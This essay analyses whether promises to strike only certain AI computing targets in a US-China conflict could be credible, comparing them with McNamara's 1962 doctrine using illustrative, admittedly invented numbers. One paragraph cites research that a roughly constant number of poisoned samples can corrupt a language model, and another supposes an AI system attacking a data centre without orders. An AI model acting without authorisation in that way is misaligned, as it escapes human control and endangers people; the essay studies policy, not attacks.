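McNamara's bargain could work only if both sides could tell military targets from cities, a reserve force survived, the rival could see and return restraint, and that restraint was expected to last.

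A promise to strike only military computing is closest to the law of war and the hardest to verify. Defence work can run on commercial machines with no outward sign, so an honest attacker with good intelligence might destroy a building that everyone else took for civilian. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely as not to keep its word, and then loses a commercial data centre. If an honest rival would attack such a building 40 percent of the time, on suspicion of military use, and a dishonest one 90 percent of the time, the chance that the rival is honest falls to

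0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Under a promise to strike only training campuses, an honest rival would almost never hit an ordinary data centre. If it did so 5 percent of the time, the loss of one would reduce the chance that the rival was honest to about 0.05. A clear limit makes cheating easier to detect, and an honest attacker is seldom mistaken for a cheat.

Training campuses are few, enormous and publicly known. Measurements such as power draw may also show whether a site is developing AI or running it for customers, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But one campus can do both. A promise to spare the civilian economy is also unlikely to last, because a government that has lost its campuses may replace them with commercial data centres, which would give its rival a reason to attack those too.

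If an attacker promises to strike all large AI sites, nobody has to know what the chips are doing. The attacker chooses targets by size and power supply, and the victim can check the result. But civilians lose the AI services that run at those sites, and the promise protects less each year as businesses come to depend on those services.

All three versions need a reserve that keeps the rival's remaining computers under threat. Missiles can do this, but cyber weapons are poorly suited to it. A government cannot demonstrate a secret way into a rival's network without giving the rival a chance to close it, and an ordinary software update may close it anyway.

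We can compare these promises using the earlier inequality for cities, (p_spare − p_hit) × V > G. Here V is the value a government places on its own protected computing, and p_spare and p_hit are the chances that this computing survives. The numbers are again invented.

| Targets the promise allows | V | p_spare | p_hit | (p_spare − p_hit) × V | G | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military computing | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | 25 | Hit |
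| Training campuses | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 | 10 | Spare |
| Training campuses, after the rival seizes commercial data centres | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 30 | 40 | Hit |
| All large AI sites | 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 30 | 10 | Spare |

V is lower in the last row because that promise already leaves civilian AI open to attack. G is low there because the remaining data centres would be little use for rebuilding an AI project. The campus promise looks best at the start of a war, but the promise that allows attacks on all large AI sites is more likely to last through one.

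### Reasons to believe the promise

One reason to believe a promise to spare the civilian economy is that few people would be at risk. A finished data centre needs few staff for its size, though a campus under construction may have thousands of workers on site. An attacker could warn them to leave, as Iran did with the employees of American companies. The locations of the largest campuses are public, so an attacker who destroyed a bank's data centre instead could hardly claim to have confused the two, and commercial satellite photographs would show the world what it had hit.

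Some military computing and AI training is already separate from the computing that the civilian economy relies on. An attacker who wanted to hit only military computing could target the Pentagon's reserved cloud regions, though they may not contain all of it. Losing a remote training campus would not stop banks from operating or shut down copies of existing models that run elsewhere.

The best reason to believe such a promise is that an attacker would gain little by breaking it. Schelling thought destroying a Soviet city would do little to weaken Soviet forces, and an attacker would likewise gain little from destroying a bank's ordinary servers. Vogt and Kollars put the power needs of a cabinet of conventional servers at 5 to 15 kilowatts, compared with more than 100 for some cabinets of AI chips. A government could not quickly convert a building full of conventional servers into a frontier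 training site, so a rival worried about AI has little reason to destroy it. The most believable promise would therefore distinguish AI from other computing, rather than military from civilian use.

### Reasons to doubt it

A promise to spare the civilian economy would cover civilian AI companies, which may be what a rival most wants to cripple. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the data centres that train and run military AI to the airfields and silos on Cold War target lists. It adds that some attacks might aim at the rival's economy, or at fields such as quantum computing, biochemistry and materials science in which AI speeds up research. In a contest over long-term power, a drug company's research cluster could be a more important target than an army's payroll system.

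A rival may not accept that a private AI company is civilian at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A Chinese officer who thinks this way would read an American promise to spare "civilian" AI as an offer to spare Chinese companies if China spares the American national AI effort.

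An attacker could also keep a promise about missiles while sabotaging civilian AI in other ways. Help Net Security reports research in which the number of poisoned training samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. It also reports that such indirect methods leave less evidence of who was responsible. An undamaged building would therefore be weak evidence of restraint, whereas a city left standing after a nuclear attack in 1962 would have been good evidence.

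The most dangerous doubt is whether a state's nuclear deterrent would still work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that some analysts fear advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to neutralise a rival's deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. But Rendall and his co-authors warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

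A sudden attack on a country's AI could cause that kind of fear. If its armed forces used AI to analyse satellite images and defend their networks, losing it would leave them partly blind, and a disarming attack might well begin that way. The attacker could insist that it was only stopping a dangerous AI project, but the first hours would look much the same either way. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats both the red lines that states would set for AI and how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be as open questions. A rival under attack can't be counted on to judge them calmly.

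### Where the comparison with 1962 breaks down

An attack on a large AI campus with conventional weapons might kill dozens or hundreds of people, whereas McNamara's lowest estimate for a Soviet strike on American military targets was 25 million dead. The lower death toll makes restraint easier to achieve, but it also makes data centres less valuable as hostages than cities. A government might risk losing its data centres in a dispute for which it would never risk New York or Shanghai. Data centres are also easier to replace, because customers can copy their data and move to another region.

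Soviet generals feared McNamara's doctrine because an American attack on their missiles could leave them too few to retaliate with. An AI project is not a retaliatory force, so a country that loses every AI campus still has its nuclear missiles and does not need to launch them before they are lost. But destroying the campuses does not protect the attacker from the retaliation it provokes. Counterforce strikes in 1962 were meant to limit damage in the war being fought, whereas destroying a training campus limits damage only in some future war.

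This removes much of the pressure to fire first but creates a different deadline. An attacker who wants to stop a model must strike before its training ends, because copies can be anywhere afterward. A developer who expects an attack has the same reason to hurry, which was RAND's objection. The deadline is months away rather than minutes, so the governments would at least have time to talk, unless one of them believed that a recursion had begun.

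The United States also has more to lose than China if attacks on data centres become normal, because it has much more compute. Brower argued that only the stronger side could want a war that spared cities, but here the stronger side also has the larger stake in sparing civilians. China may be less able to exploit this than the gap in compute implies, since in the strike model it must destroy more sites than the United States must, with shorter-range forces.

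A bargain over computing might have to last through years of rivalry, much longer than the hours or days of war that a bargain over cities had to survive. Patell and Guest identify two problems with long promises in their study of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The power shift problem is that a promise requiring little sacrifice now may require a great deal once the country is much stronger. The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change, as when McNamara abandoned his own doctrine while still in office.

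Patell and Guest are more hopeful about uncertain rivals, because a government that doubts whether superintelligence is near, or whether its rival would abuse it, needs less reassurance to refrain from attacking. The same should hold for a promise about targets, which a rival need not fully believe as long as waiting looks better than striking. On Mazarr's reading, Chinese experts see the AI competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden defeat, so an offer of restraint would meet less fear now than in a crisis.

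### Separate sites, protected lists and the new channel

The most direct remedy is to separate AI data centres from other computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this, and also proposes keeping them away from sensitive military sites, to make inspection easier. Other power-hungry work in a building would confuse measurements of its electricity use, and inspectors on a military base might learn secrets. The paper rates separating AI from other computing as highly feasible. Separation would also prevent an attack on an AI building from destroying a hospital's records.

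Separating military work from commercial AI would cost more, because armed forces want the companies' best chips and the option of renting more in an emergency. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty to protect civilians requires strict physical separation. Moving military work out of commercial clouds during a crisis could look like preparation for war, as Soviet officers had said of moving bases away from cities. A government that wants the protection of separation should therefore make the move in peacetime.

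Engineers have proposed building the separation between civilian and military AI into the chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are devices that would check what an AI chip is doing and enforce agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a rule that would let a model run only on approved devices, so that a government could show that its civilian AI stayed in known civilian data centres. Such a rule would address the problem that a model trained in one place can be used for war in another.

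Checking every civilian chip for military work would be a much larger task. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents as speculative its proposal that a device might detect when it is operating a military drone and lock itself. It also suggests that such checks may be unnecessary where intelligence agencies can already find the military sites. A rival would still have to trust the device, which may be difficult if the other side designed it, and chips already in use lack one.

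A government could instead declare certain data centres protected, promise to keep military work out of them, and let inspectors and cameras verify this. Harding, of CSIS, would by contrast threaten retaliation without naming the protected companies, so an enemy who wanted to show restraint would have no list to follow. But if a list were published, an enemy may assume that every site left off it is military.

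Patell and Guest would call a public promise to spare the civilian economy "tying hands", meaning a step that increases the penalty for breaking a promise later. They doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy. A list of protected sites has better support than most promises of this kind, because the companies that own the sites would have a commercial interest in refusing military customers there. The promise would be harder to believe after the first attack, because it would also have to rule out seizing protected data centres to rebuild a lost AI project, and a government that believed its survival was at stake would probably seize them.

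Resilience works whether or not the rival believes a promise. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI progress, but he admits that there is too little trust for pledges alone and relies more on hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer a resilient AI industry to an all-out race. But a hidden site cannot appear on a list of protected sites, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. Banks and hospitals, by contrast, can keep copies of their data in several regions without hiding anything, as the Amazon customers who lost least in the Gulf had done.

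On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If a cyberattack of unknown origin hit a data centre, or an AI system attacked one without orders, a government could use the channel to quickly deny ordering the attack. Whether the other side believed the denial would depend on how much it trusted that government.

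The announcement covered incidents and dialogue, not which computers either side would spare in a war. To discuss that, American and Chinese officials would each have to say which of their country's commercial data centres do military work. The 1963 hotline committed Washington and Moscow to equally little. Six years later they began talks on limiting their missiles, and each side could at least count the missiles the other had built.
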